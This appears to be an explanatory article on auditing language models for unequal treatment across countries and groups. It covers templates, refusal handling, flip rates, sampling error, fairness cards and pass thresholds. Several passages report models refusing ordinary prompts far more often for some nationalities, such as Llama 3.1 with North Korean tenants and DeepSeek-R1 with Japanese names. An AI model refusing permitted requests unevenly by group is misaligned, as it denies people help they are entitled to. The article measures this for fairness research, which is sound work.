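# Fairness audits of language model outputs across countries: what small group gaps do and do not show

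## How a group-gap audit works and what it is used to claim

A fairness audit of a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) checks whether the model's outputs differ between groups that should be treated the same. In a country audit, the auditor runs many prompts, sorts the outputs by country and works out an average score or flag rate for each one. The group gap is the difference between these averages. Some auditors report the result on a fairness card, a structured disclosure of methods and findings that Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, proposed for generative models. People often take a small gap to show that the model neither favours nor penalises any country. Whether the gap supports that conclusion depends on how the auditor measured it.

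### From prompts to a gap

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a basic design in which one auditor, for example a regulator, prepares the queries, sends them to the model and uses its decisions to estimate a measure of fairness. This kind of audit needs no access to the model's internals.

If an audit's prompts about Sweden concern trade and its prompts about Algeria concern corruption, a gap between the two countries may come entirely from the topics. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, avoided this problem by using templates. For each task, they had another model write about 1,000 sentences with a blank for the country's name. One task was to judge a country's diplomatic credibility, and one of its sentences describes a country whose "funding claims collapsed when partners requested verification". The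 right label is "Not Credible" whichever name fills the blank, so any change in the model's label must come from the name.

Elbouanani and colleagues then combined the model's probabilities for the possible labels into one number, which was higher when the labels were more favourable. They compared that number with the average for all the names tried in the same sentence, scaled the difference by how much the numbers varied between names, and averaged the results over sentences. A country with a score of zero fared like the typical country. Across sixteen models and three languages, Western and wealthier countries scored higher than the Global South.

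Free text is harder because it needs a scorer to turn each output into a number or a flag. The scorer can be a rule, a trained classifier, a second language model, or a human rater. Before scoring, the auditor also has to decide how to handle refusals. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, gave three small open models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with a history of mental illness, in situations such as renting a room or minding children. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of the 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of the 60 about Americans, while the other two models refused none.

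Many audits drop refusals as non-answers, which hides the difference in refusal rates between groups. Kashif and colleagues found that keeping refusals in the scored set was no better. Several of the seven scorers they tried rated a polite refusal as free of bias, so including refusals made the group that the model refused more often look better treated. With Llama as the judge, North Korean responses drew 2.38 times as many flags as American ones without the refusals and 2.03 times as many with them. A word list called HurtLex flagged every refusal, but only because the list contains "can" and the software had split "can't" in two. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate as a separate outcome.

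Whether an audit counts refusals as failures can change the gap it reports, even when most models show small gaps. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested reasoning with names from seven nationality groups. For 23 of 29 models, accuracy on every group was within 4.7 percentage points of accuracy on the neutral letters X and Y. The clear exception was DeepSeek-R1:7b, which declined to answer 46% of the items with Indian names and 87% of those with Japanese names. Its accuracy varied across nationalities by about 6 points on the items it answered, but by roughly 21 points when refusals counted as failures.

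The last step is to average the results by country. For a yes-or-no flag, the average is the share of outputs with the flag. *Need or Reputation?* (2026), a study of academic gatekeeping decisions, did the equivalent for 112 countries by counting how often each model selected each country in head-to-head comparisons. One model, Gemma, picked Georgia more often than almost any other country of the Global South, possibly because Georgia is also a US state.

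### What "country" can mean

Even when the name is unambiguous, the country label can mean different things. It may be the country an output is about, as in the credibility sentences above. It may be the stated or implied nationality of a person in the prompt, as with the North Korean tenant. Or it may be the prompt's locale, meaning the language the user writes in or the place the text comes from.

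Locale is the loosest of these. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) asked chatbots about matters such as unemployment insurance without naming a country, and annotators sorted 2,520 answers by the country whose rules each one assumed. The assumed country tended to follow the language of the question. Language is a poor guide to where the user lives, since people in Germany and China also write in English. Place of origin has a similar weakness. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026), which used test material from Reddit communities, warns that a post's community does not establish the writer's nationality, and that such comparisons cannot separate the effect of language from the effect of country.

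An audit that uses one meaning is therefore weak evidence about the others. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) varied the prompt language and the nationality the model had to adopt, and compared American with Chinese models. Language, adopted nationality and the model's own origin each had a separate effect on how closely the answers matched those of real Americans or Chinese. So a model might label news about Nigeria even-handedly but refuse questions about Nigerian tenants, and an audit built on news sentences would not detect the refusals.

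Audit results also depend on how a prompt conveys nationality. In *Obscured but Not Erased*, Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025) took questions from BBQ, a standard test of social stereotypes, and replaced stated nationalities with first names, so that "Indian family" became "Santhosh's family". They looked at questions where the text gives no basis for choosing between two people and the right answer is "Unknown". With names, GPT-4o's error rate was 68% of what it had been with stated nationalities, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's was 76%, so some of the errors depended on the explicit label. Names are an imperfect substitute, though, because people of different nationalities share them. Mohammed, for example, is now among the most common names for newborns in Britain.

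*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment on race and gender in the United States, supports the same conclusion. It used 14.8 million prompts that signalled the user's group by first name, dialect, earlier conversation or plain statement. When the type of signal was the same, the shifts in the model's answers for Black and White users were almost the same from prompt to prompt, with a correlation of about 0.98. When the group was the same but the type of signal differed, the correlation was only about 0.66. In some cases the direction of the group difference changed with the signal. The study did not cover nationality, but it gives little reason to assume that a passport, a surname and a dialect are interchangeable as signals of it.

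### The statistics

With two countries, the natural statistic is the mean difference, which is one country's average minus the other's. With more than two, auditors usually take the highest average minus the lowest. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to a widely used open-source toolkit, defines its standard difference this way and its ratio as the lowest average divided by the highest. The worst-group value is the average of the country that fares worst, which for a harmful flag is the highest flag rate.

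The gap and the ratio depend only on the countries with the highest and lowest rates, so the other rates can vary between those two without changing either number. Ratios are also calculated in different ways. Fairlearn's ratio can never exceed 1, while Kashif and colleagues divide the North Korean rate by the American rate and get figures above 2.

When a model flags few people, a gap between groups will nearly always look small in percentage points, even if the ratio is large. If it flags 1% of people from one country and 2% from another, the gap is one percentage point, but people from the second country are flagged twice as often. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated bank transfers from 21 countries. The sender's country had small absolute effects on the predicted risk, but they were not negligible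 relative to the share of US transfers that the models flagged.

Flip rates work differently. They compare labels item by item, and an item flips if its label changes between two runs.

| Rate | What the auditor changes between runs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Swap flip rate | The country cue | All other wording |
| Paraphrase flip rate | The wording | The country cue and the meaning |
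| Rerun flip rate, or instability floor | Nothing | The entire input |

Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a flag on one run and none on the next. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measure this with a rerun rate. They run an identical input several times and count how often two of the runs disagree. Their swap rate is the share of cases in which the label under one description of a person differs from the label under another. Neither rate records the direction of a change, so twenty changes that all hurt one country count the same as ten that hurt it and ten that help it.

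The paraphrase flip rate depends on how changes are counted. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) defines two measures. One compares the original answer with the majority answer across several rewordings, and the other counts a question as unstable if any two versions disagree. The second can rise but not fall as the auditor adds rewordings, so a reader needs to know how many there were. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which uses a model to label how exposed job tasks are to automation, reworded its instructions three ways for 1,000 tasks. Between 84.3% and 88.7% of the labels stayed the same, a flip rate of roughly 11% to 16%.

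All of these are estimates from a sample. A different set of prompts, or another run of the same ones, would give somewhat different averages, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a flag rate *p* from *n* independent outputs, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so halving it takes four times as many outputs for each country.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range, usually a 95% interval that extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. If many auditors repeated the study, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. Kashif and colleagues built theirs by redrawing their prompts at random 10,000 times, recomputing the ratio each time and keeping the middle 95% of the results. They kept all the responses to a prompt together because responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so 200 outputs from 20 prompts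 hold less information than 200 outputs from 200 prompts. Their refusal ratio was 2.15, with an interval from 1.52 to 3.31. The ratio for one judge's flags was 4.96, with an interval from 2.35 to 16.17, which is good evidence of a difference but very poor evidence of its size.

An invented audit of ten countries, with 200 outputs for each, shows how these numbers fit together. The scorer flags 10% of outputs on average, 8% for the lowest country and 12% for the highest, so the gap is 4 percentage points. When the auditor swaps only the country, 6% of the labels change, compared with 5.5% when the auditor reruns identical inputs.

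### Three claims that a small gap may support

A reader might take that result to mean that the measured averages are close. This claim covers only the 2,000 outputs measured, so checking it takes only arithmetic and a judgment about what counts as close. A four-point gap may be trivial if the flag adds a caution to a travel article but serious if it delays a visa.

A stronger claim is that the true averages are close. These are the flag rates that the model and scorer would produce for each country over an unlimited number of outputs from the same kinds of prompt. Standard errors matter for this claim because averages from 200 outputs can be close by chance. The kind of prompt also matters. Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, ran five models on five sets of prompts and found that a single model's measured risks varied far more between prompt sets than risks varied between models.

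The claim people usually care about, that the model does not systematically favour or penalise any country, does not follow from the other two. A systematic pattern recurs in the same direction, but it can be small. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) added a single country cue to otherwise fixed prompts about questions from Brazil's national exam and reports "small yet systematic shifts" in the difficulty estimates. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of judicial fairness, found no significant association between a model's country of origin and its fairness scores, and concluded that fairness "does not systematically differ" by origin, at least among the models it covered. That conclusion is stronger than the finding, because a study can fail to detect a difference that exists.

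An average can also understate bias when effects in opposite directions cancel. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, scored ten models on stereotype items in English and seven other languages. A score of 0.5 means no preference between a stereotype and its opposite. Individual items in the other languages scored as far from 0.5 as the English items did. But they followed a different pattern, and the average moved towards neutral, from 0.536 in English to 0.506 in Hindi.

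The correct scores also depend on the kind of text. In the template sentences of Elbouanani and colleagues, the text determines the correct label, so equal treatment means equal scores. With reports of actual violence, a model that gave every country the same risk score would be wrong about most of them, because countries differ in how much violence they have. A model's accuracy may also vary by country. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026), every model classified conflict events in Nigeria much more accurately than events in Cameroon. Flag rates could be equal despite such a difference in accuracy if false alarms in one country happened to balance missed events in the other.

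An auditor can use statistical theory to determine how strongly the measured averages support a claim about the true averages. To support a claim that a model systematically treats countries differently, the auditor also needs repeated runs, experiments that change only the country, checks of the scorer against outside records, and observation of the system people actually use.

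## What fairness cards record and what the filled examples show

A second auditor checking the hypothetical ten-country audit would need to know which prompts the first auditor used, what they counted as a flag and how they handled refusals. Vladimirova and colleagues at Criteo AI Lab propose the Fairness Card, a form for recording such choices. They want developers to publish one with each model or product release, and researchers to publish one with any paper that claims to improve fairness.

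### The fields of a card

The auditor starts a card by giving the system's version and saying whether the audit covered the bare model or the product people use, which may add hidden instructions, filters and its own rules for refusing. The auditor then states the intended uses and the harms in scope. These can be representational harms (such as stereotyped portrayals), access harms (such as refusals to help) or allocative harms (such as the loss of a job or a loan).

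The auditor lists each group, explains how the prompts or outputs show who belongs to it, and covers at least the pairwise combinations of the main attributes, such as gender with religion.

The longest entry describes the test. The auditor groups the prompts into families by task, such as continuing a story or writing a memo, and gives the paraphrases used within each family. The entry also includes the number of outputs per prompt, the decoding settings (which control how randomly the model picks its words), and the seeds (the numbers that start the random draws).

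The auditor needs rules for recognising and handling refusals. The auditor can keep refusals in the scored set, exclude them or score them separately, but has to say which and report the refusal rate for each group, as Kashif and colleagues also recommend.

The card also identifies the exact scorer. If the audit ends in a pass or a fail, the auditor should set the threshold in advance or justify it. The remaining fields cover attempts to reduce bias, their side effects, and monitoring after release. An academic card can be shorter than a company's. A company that cannot release its data can still publish a card, as long as it explains what it is withholding, why, and who had access.

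Model cards, an earlier format from 2019, describe a trained model, ideally with results broken down by subgroup. They do not require the auditor to list prompt families, and they rarely cover refusals or the effect of decoding settings and seeds. These omissions mattered less for classifiers, which usually give one fixed answer to each input.

### The Qwen audit

Vladimirova and colleagues filled in a fairness card for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They compared Christian men, Muslim men, Christian women and Muslim women, and every prompt named the group, as in "a woman who is Muslim". The person in each prompt was a CEO, a nurse, an engineer or a teacher. The researchers used four families of prompts, for a description of a job applicant, a story, a summary of a workplace incident, and a human-resources (HR) memo assessing a candidate.

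With five paraphrases per family, this made 320 prompts. The team ran each prompt with five seeds at each of two decoding settings, which gave 3,200 outputs, or 800 per group.

The scorer was a set of word lists. An output counted as stereotyped if it contained any of twelve words, including "submissive", "fanatical", "emotional" and "quiet". The published card, *Fairness Card — Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct* (2026), flags the model if the rate for the worst group exceeds 5% in any prompt family.

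Averaged over the whole test, the groups looked similar. The largest gap was 6.0 percentage points, in how often the outputs used a title such as "Mr." or "Ms.". The gap was 5.1 points for stereotype words, 1.1 for demeaning words and about 0.1 for refusals. Even in these averages, the stereotype rate for Muslim men was about twice the rate for Muslim women.

The rates for each family look very different. The table gives the share of outputs that contained a stereotype word.

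| Prompt family | Christian men | Muslim men | Christian women | Muslim women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant | 6.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Story | 21.0% | 23.0% | 18.5% | 13.5% |
| Workplace incident | 4.0% | 13.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| HR memo | 0.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| All families | 8.0% | 10.4% | 6.6% | 5.3% |

Vladimirova and colleagues stress the contrast between stories and memos. All four groups are above 5% in the stories, but none is above 5% in the memos. An auditor who tested only memos would therefore pass a model that an auditor who tested only stories would flag for all four groups.

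Gaps in opposite directions also cancel in the totals. The average rate across men and women is 3.75 points higher for Christians than for Muslims in the job descriptions, but 6.75 points higher for Muslims in the workplace incidents. Each gap has the same direction for men and for women. Over all four families, the two religions differ by only half a point.

The direction of the gap also varied by occupation. Among CEOs, 12% of the outputs about Muslim men contained a stereotype word, compared with 3% for Christian men. Among nurses, the figures were 5.5% and 15%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each group's rate in a single family is based on 200 outputs from 20 prompts.

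The scorer probably explains part of the contrast between families. It counts "quiet" wherever the word appears, so it flags a story that opens in a quiet office. The stories were also longer than the memos, at about 130 words compared with about 100, so the listed words had more chances to appear. The team chose word lists because anyone can rerun them, but acknowledges that the lists miss implied stereotypes.

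A different word list, one of cautionary words such as "risk" or "concern", would have made the memos look worst. They contained nearly two such words each, while the job descriptions contained almost none. However, several of the memo prompts ask for risks or concerns.

Decoding mattered less on average. The more random setting changed the groups' overall stereotype rates by between −0.2 and +2.3 points. But an auditor who used only the less random setting would have flagged the memo family too. Memos passed the 5% rule with a rate of 4% for Muslim men, which the team got by averaging 7% at the less random setting and 1% at the more random one, with 100 outputs in each.

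To measure the effect of chance alone, the team also took one paraphrase from each family and varied only the seed. The rate for the worst group ranged from 9.4% to 12.5% over five seeds. Each group had only 32 outputs per seed in this run, so that range is the difference between three and four flagged outputs. This difference could change the verdict under a 10% threshold, but not under the card's 5% rule.

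The audit barely tested the refusal rules. The scorer counted two refusals in 3,200 outputs, both in stories. Because it treats the word "sorry" as a refusal, either could be a character apologising.

### The Mistral probe

Vladimirova and colleagues found a stronger effect of decoding in a model that the French company Mistral offers customers. In May 2026 they told the model that one of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a top manager and the other an assistant, and asked it to guess which was which. Some prompts added that one liked birdwatching and the other did not like travelling. They varied the wording, the order of the names, the hobbies, the decoding setting and the seed, and collected 300 answers.

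When Elena was the birdwatcher, the model at its less random setting picked her as manager in 50% of answers and Philippe in 26%. The rest were unclear. At the more random setting, it picked Elena in 26% and Philippe in 28%. So an auditor would report a large lead for Elena at the first setting and a slight lead for Philippe at the second.

Each of these percentages comes from 50 answers, so Philippe led by 14 answers to 13. The evidence that Elena's lead shrank is much stronger than the evidence that it reversed.

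Wording and name order also seemed to matter. At the more random setting, again with Elena as the birdwatcher, the share of answers that made Philippe the manager ranged from 0% to 60% across ten combinations of wording and name order. However, each combination had only five answers.

The model's explanations also changed. In one answer, Philippe was the manager, and birdwatching was a hobby he could pursue locally. In another answer to the same prompt, Elena was the manager, and birdwatching often required travel. An auditor who read only one answer might take its explanation as evidence of a settled stereotype.

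The team tested "mistral-small-latest", a label for whichever version Mistral currently serves. An auditor who repeats the probe with the same label a year later may be testing a different model, so the card needs a date as well as the model's name.

### Pass and fail thresholds

The Qwen card's pass-or-fail rule applies a 5% threshold to the rate for the worst group and ignores the gap between groups. A model with a rate of 20% for every group would fail despite having no gap. The HR memos passed even though the rate for Muslim men was 4.0%, eight times the 0.5% rate for Christian men. *Fairness Card — Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct* justifies the 5% figure only by calling it deliberately lenient and noting that it gives opposite verdicts for stories and memos.

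The best-known threshold for comparing groups is the four-fifths rule from American employment law. The EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, sets it out in guidelines that date from 1978. If an employer selects one race, sex or ethnic group at less than 80% of the rate of the most selected group, federal agencies will generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact. If the most selected group is selected at a rate of 50%, the threshold for the other groups is 40%.

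The guidelines treat this as a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

The legal status of the rule is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review.

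New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 uses the same kind of ratio but sets no minimum. It requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group.

The invented ten-country audit passes or fails depending on which of these rules the auditor picks. Its flag rates run from 8% to 12%, all above 5%, so it fails the Qwen card's rule. If "not flagged" is the favourable outcome, the worst-off country gets it 88% of the time and the best-off country 92%, a ratio of 0.96, which passes a four-fifths test. But dividing the flag rates instead gives 8/12, or 0.67, which fails the same test.

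More data would not settle which rule to use. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, show this with data from an earlier study in which language models ranked résumés from equally qualified candidates whose names signalled their race and gender. For one model, GritLM, they compared how often white men's and Black men's résumés made the top 50 in each screening, dividing the lower selection rate by the higher.

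The average ratio was 0.763 (95% confidence interval 0.759 to 0.768), but individual screenings ranged from 0.042 to 1. With the usual threshold of 0.8, 55.4% of screenings counted as discriminatory. The share fell to 20.7% when Wilson and colleagues used a threshold of 0.666, which they derived from the smallest difference that would be statistically significant with 50 candidates. Both shares had confidence intervals of about ±1 percentage point, so nearly all the uncertainty came from the choice of threshold.

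Because the ratio always divides the lower rate by the higher one, it does not show which group fared worse, and chance differences alone will pull its average below 1. The original study did report which group was favored. Résumés with white names were significantly preferred in 85.1% of its tests and those with Black names in 8.6%.

Most hiring audits do not provide enough information for this kind of reanalysis. Wilson and colleagues checked 28 sets of results from published studies of hiring tools, and 21 gave single numbers with no measure of variability. They propose the AI Risk Report Card, which separately reports the size of a harm, the statistical uncertainty, and the strength of the underlying knowledge. In their example, they rate the knowledge about résumé screening as weak, partly because the experiment left out human reviewers. They have not yet tested whether the card helps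 readers.

### What a card cannot do

Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge that a card standardises disclosure but does not make a model fair. An auditor could try a dozen prompt families and publish only the four that make the model look best, and every entry on the card would still be true. Vladimirova and colleagues recommend keeping the same prompt families from one version of a model to the next, which makes such selective reporting harder but does not correct a bad initial choice.

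A card also does not settle which groups and harms matter. If a company changes its filters or its model without notice, even a complete card may no longer describe the current system.

Some critics of standard forms worry that companies will fill them in as a formality and then cite them as proof of fairness. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that the card sets no definition of fairness and only shows the auditor's choices so that others can dispute them. That answer is reasonable for researchers but less convincing for a customer or an official who sees the word "passed" and never reads the prompt list.

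The case for cards also depends on how often verdicts change with the test. Vladimirova and colleagues say a special standard for fairness would be less urgent if large studies found that conclusions stayed the same across prompts, decoding settings and scorers, and that refusals did not differ systematically. Their own evidence, from one small open model and 300 answers from another system, shows that a verdict can change but not that most verdicts would.

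### Filling in the ten-country card

For the ten-country audit, a checkable card would need at least these entries.

| Field | What a second auditor needs |
|---|---|
| System | Exact version and test date; bare model or served product; any system prompt and filters |
| Country label | Whether it means the subject of the output, a person's nationality or the prompt's locale; the words that convey it; why these ten countries |
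| Harm | What a flag does to someone, and whether all ten countries ought to have equal rates |
| Prompts | The full list, sorted by family, with the same templates for every country |
| Decoding | Settings, seeds and number of outputs per prompt |
| Refusals | How the auditor recognised them in each language, how many there were for each country, and how they were handled |
| Scorer | The word list, or the model version and its instructions; the score at which an output gets a flag |
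| Decision rule | The statistic and the threshold, fixed before the test, with a reason |
| Results | Flagged outputs and total outputs for every country in every family |

The refusal entry can change the result more than any other. Suppose the model refused 50 of the 200 prompts about one country, and the scorer flagged 18 of the remaining 150 outputs. The flag rate is 12% if the auditor drops the refusals, 9% if the auditor counts them as unflagged outputs, and 34% if the auditor counts them as failures. Readers need the counts to work out all three rates.

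The results entry would expose gaps that cancel out in the total, and show how little data there is for each prompt family. If the 200 outputs for each country are split evenly over four prompt families, each family has 50, and a flag rate of 10% means five flagged outputs. The auditor would then have to collect more outputs or limit the claim to the total.

Even the Qwen card gives only the worst group's rate in each family. It doesn't name that group or give the other three rates, so a reader has to go to the paper's appendix to work out a gap.

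The auditor should also state how many pairs of outputs went into each flip rate (6% for swaps, 5.5% for reruns) and how many of the swap changes went against each country.

Published counts also let readers catch mistakes. The project page for the Qwen audit, Criteo AI Lab's *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026), lists stereotype rates of 0.5% to 6.5% for the HR memos, which would fail the 5% rule. The highest rate in the paper's tables is 4%, which passes. The team released all 3,200 outputs and the scoring code, so anyone can rerun the count.

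## What statistical theory says about a small gap

Even with a complete card, how much an auditor can infer from the 4-point gap in the ten-country audit also depends on sampling error. With 200 outputs per country and a true flag rate of 10%, the standard error of each country's rate is √(0.1 × 0.9/200), or about 2.1 percentage points.

If the model treated all ten countries alike and every output were an independent draw, the measured rates would still differ by chance. The highest of ten normally distributed rates would exceed the lowest by 3.078 standard errors on average, which here is about 6.5 points. The audit's gap is smaller than that, so it is no evidence that the model treats any country differently.

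A small gap is also weak evidence that the model treats all countries the same. If an auditor chose two countries before seeing any results and found flag rates of 12% and 8%, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to +10 points. The model may treat the two countries identically, or it may flag the first 10 points more often.

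If the countries were identical and the samples independent, fewer than one audit in ten would produce a gap as small as 4 points. The gap may be this small by chance, or because the auditor used the same prompts for every country, which would mean the samples are not independent. Shared prompts make the countries' rates rise and fall together, which narrows the gap that chance produces. If the prompts were shared, the auditor should compare countries prompt by prompt, which usually gives a narrower interval than −2 to +10.

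Dependence between outputs can also make the standard error too small. Suppose each country has its own 20 prompts with ten outputs each, and the labels of two outputs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the flag rate then grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8. The 200 outputs provide about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the gap expected from chance rises to almost 11 points.

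*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), a study of how typing errors affect models that judge text for bias, dealt with this problem by counting questions instead of items, because its 3,822 items came from only 42 questions. For one judge, Llama, typing errors created more findings of bias than they removed in 41 of the 42 questions, so a few unusual questions could not explain the result.

The usual standard error also leaves out the effect of the auditor's choice of wording. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested eight models on 200 stereotype statements with 401 prompt templates. For the same number of responses, the bias score differed from the score over a fixed set of 18 conditions by an average of 10.63 points when all the responses used one template, and by 1.86 points when they used templates picked at random. An auditor who uses a single template can therefore report a small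 standard error and still be far from the result that other templates would give.

### Why the gap grows with the number of countries

Adding a country to an audit can widen the gap between the highest and lowest rate but cannot narrow it. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, calculate how much the gap widens by chance alone.

Suppose *k* groups have averages that are independent draws from the same distribution, and let *F*(*x*) be the chance that a draw is at or below *x*. A value *x* lies between the lowest and highest draw unless all the draws are at or below it, which has probability *F*(*x*)^*k*, or all are above it, which has probability (1 − *F*(*x*))^*k*. Adding up the remaining probability over every value of *x* gives the expected gap:

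E[*R*ₖ] = ∫ [1 − *F*(*x*)^*k* − (1 − *F*(*x*))^*k*] d*x*

For normal draws, the results are as follows.

| Number of groups | Expected gap, in standard errors | Ratio to the expected gap between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 2.52 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 2.73 |

AgentFairBench gives a model invented profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients, and changes only the name, which signals one of six combinations of race and gender. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the gap between the six groups with the typical difference between two runs of the same input. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, and they took this as evidence of substantial disparity. They later realized that a six-group gap should be about 2.25 times a two-run difference even if names have no effect.

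An auditor of ten countries could easily repeat the mistake. If the highest and lowest countries differ by 4 points, the fair comparison is with 6.5 points, the average gap between the highest and lowest of ten independent samples of 200 outputs for the same country. Two such samples would differ by about 2.4 points on average, and comparing the 4-point gap with that figure makes it look like more than noise.

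To make the baseline comparable to the gap they measure, Morla and colleagues now run each input at least twice to see how much the model's scores vary, simulate six scores with that amount of noise, and use the average gap between the simulated scores as the baseline. They do this separately for each profile, because the model's scores may vary more for some applicants than for others. Gaps exceeded the baseline in 32 of 40 sets of results under the old comparison, but in only 10 under the new one. The same inflation affects the share of items whose label differs for at least one country, so an auditor should not compare that share with the rate at which labels change between two runs.

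### Small gaps with a consistent order

The size of a gap does not show whether the same country keeps coming last. Suppose a model gives one country a risk score one point higher than another's on each of ten prompts. One point may be tiny compared with the noise in any single score. But if the country made no difference, each prompt would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of all ten favouring the same one would be 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.2%.

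The randomisation test in AgentFairBench extends this idea to six groups. Each profile has six scores, one per group. If the name has no effect, those scores could equally well have gone to the groups in any order. Morla and colleagues therefore shuffle the group labels within each profile 10,000 times, each time recomputing the six group averages and recording the gap between the highest and the lowest. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the real one.

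They shuffle within profiles because a strong applicant scores well under any name, and shuffling between profiles would mix up the applicant's strength with the effect of the name. The test does not require the noise to be normally distributed. Hemerik (2026) explains in *Multiple Testing* that it is enough for the shuffled data to be as likely as the real data if the groups did not matter.

The test has to use the gap between group averages, not the average gap within profiles. Shuffling the labels doesn't change each profile's highest and lowest scores, so the average gap within profiles would be the same in every shuffle and the p-value would always be 1.

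Morla and colleagues applied both methods to 7,909 decisions by three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and the open model Llama 3.1 8B. They compared 34 combinations of model, type of decision and prompt style, and adjusted the p-values for the number of tests. The table shows the six combinations where one of the methods gave a positive result. In the third column, a value of 1 means the gap is as large as noise alone would produce.

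| Model and decision | Prompt style | Gap within profiles, relative to noise | Adjusted p-value for a consistent order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, hiring | Decide directly | 0.97 | 0.003 |
| Llama, hiring | Decide directly | 0.79 | 0.005 |
| Fable, hiring | Simulate a panel | 0.99 | 0.011 |
| Sonnet, hiring | Simulate a panel | 0.90 | 0.042 |
| Llama, hiring | Reason first | 1.89 | 0.667 |
| Llama, lending | May ask for information | 2.40 | 1.000 |

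In the first four rows, the gaps are no wider than noise would produce, but the order of the groups is more consistent than would be likely by chance. In the last two rows, the gaps are wide, but the order changes from profile to profile.

The evidence for the wide gaps is poor. Llama often gave the same score when asked again, so the noise estimate was close to zero and the ratio was unstable. For the lending result, the confidence interval runs from 1.22 to 13.83. Morla and colleagues advise a cautious reader to discount both rows.

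The evidence for a consistent order is better, though the effect is small. White men's names had the lowest average score in all four combinations, between 1.4 and 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale. They also came last in both halves of the hiring profiles when each half was analysed separately. But the test shows only that the labels matter, not which group is at a disadvantage. Each group had only five names, so one or two unusual names could have caused part of the effect.

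To support the claim that a model does not systematically favour or penalise any country, an auditor has to compare the gaps with noise and also test whether the same countries keep scoring high or low from prompt to prompt. An auditor who did only the first would have cleared all four hiring results. In the ten-country audit, comparing 4 points with 6.5 likewise tests only the spread of the rates.

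### Upward bias and its correction

The measured gap between the highest and lowest group is larger on average than the true gap. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups. All six measures they tried, including the gap and the ratio, overstated the true differences between groups. With more groups, each group was smaller and the error was larger. A model could therefore look less fair by language than by age just because there are more languages than age bands.

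Lum and colleagues derive the exact error in the measured variance between groups. On average, the variance of the measured rates equals the variance of the true rates plus the average squared standard error. An auditor can estimate the second term and subtract it.

In the ten-country audit, the squared standard error is about 4.5 squared percentage points. Ten rates that average 10% and lie between 8% and 12% cannot have a variance above about 4.4, so the corrected estimate is negative. Lum and colleagues set negative estimates to zero.

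Confidence intervals built by resampling the data need a further correction, because the measured rates already contain one round of chance variation and resampling adds another. In a simulation with 100 groups of 50 people and no true differences, the 95% intervals for the uncorrected variance never contained the true value. Subtracting one round of variation did not help, but subtracting both gave intervals that contained the true value 99.7% of the time.

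The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and checked how often it recognised high earners of different races and ages. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero, which suggested that the model worked better for some groups than others, but the corrected intervals included zero.

Chance inflates gaps on average over many audits, but a single audit can still understate the true gap. The true gap in the ten-country audit could therefore be larger than the 4 points observed. If the true flag rates for two countries are 16% and 8%, about one in nine audits with 200 outputs per country will show a gap of 4 points or less.

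Countries' rates can differ even when the corrected variance is zero. Suppose a model has a flag rate of 10% in nine countries and 14% in a tenth. Roughly three in ten audits would still give a corrected variance of zero, because the tenth country's extra flags are hard to distinguish from noise in the other rates.

The correction also deals only with sampling error, so it cannot recover a difference that the scorer missed. Lum and colleagues warn that "small measured disparities do not guarantee that the system is fair".

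### How small groups limit an audit

Some groups are so small that no result could show unfair treatment. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate this limit. If a system rejects half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections to count as significantly disadvantaged. If the system rejects 90% of all applicants, even a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 35 members to count.

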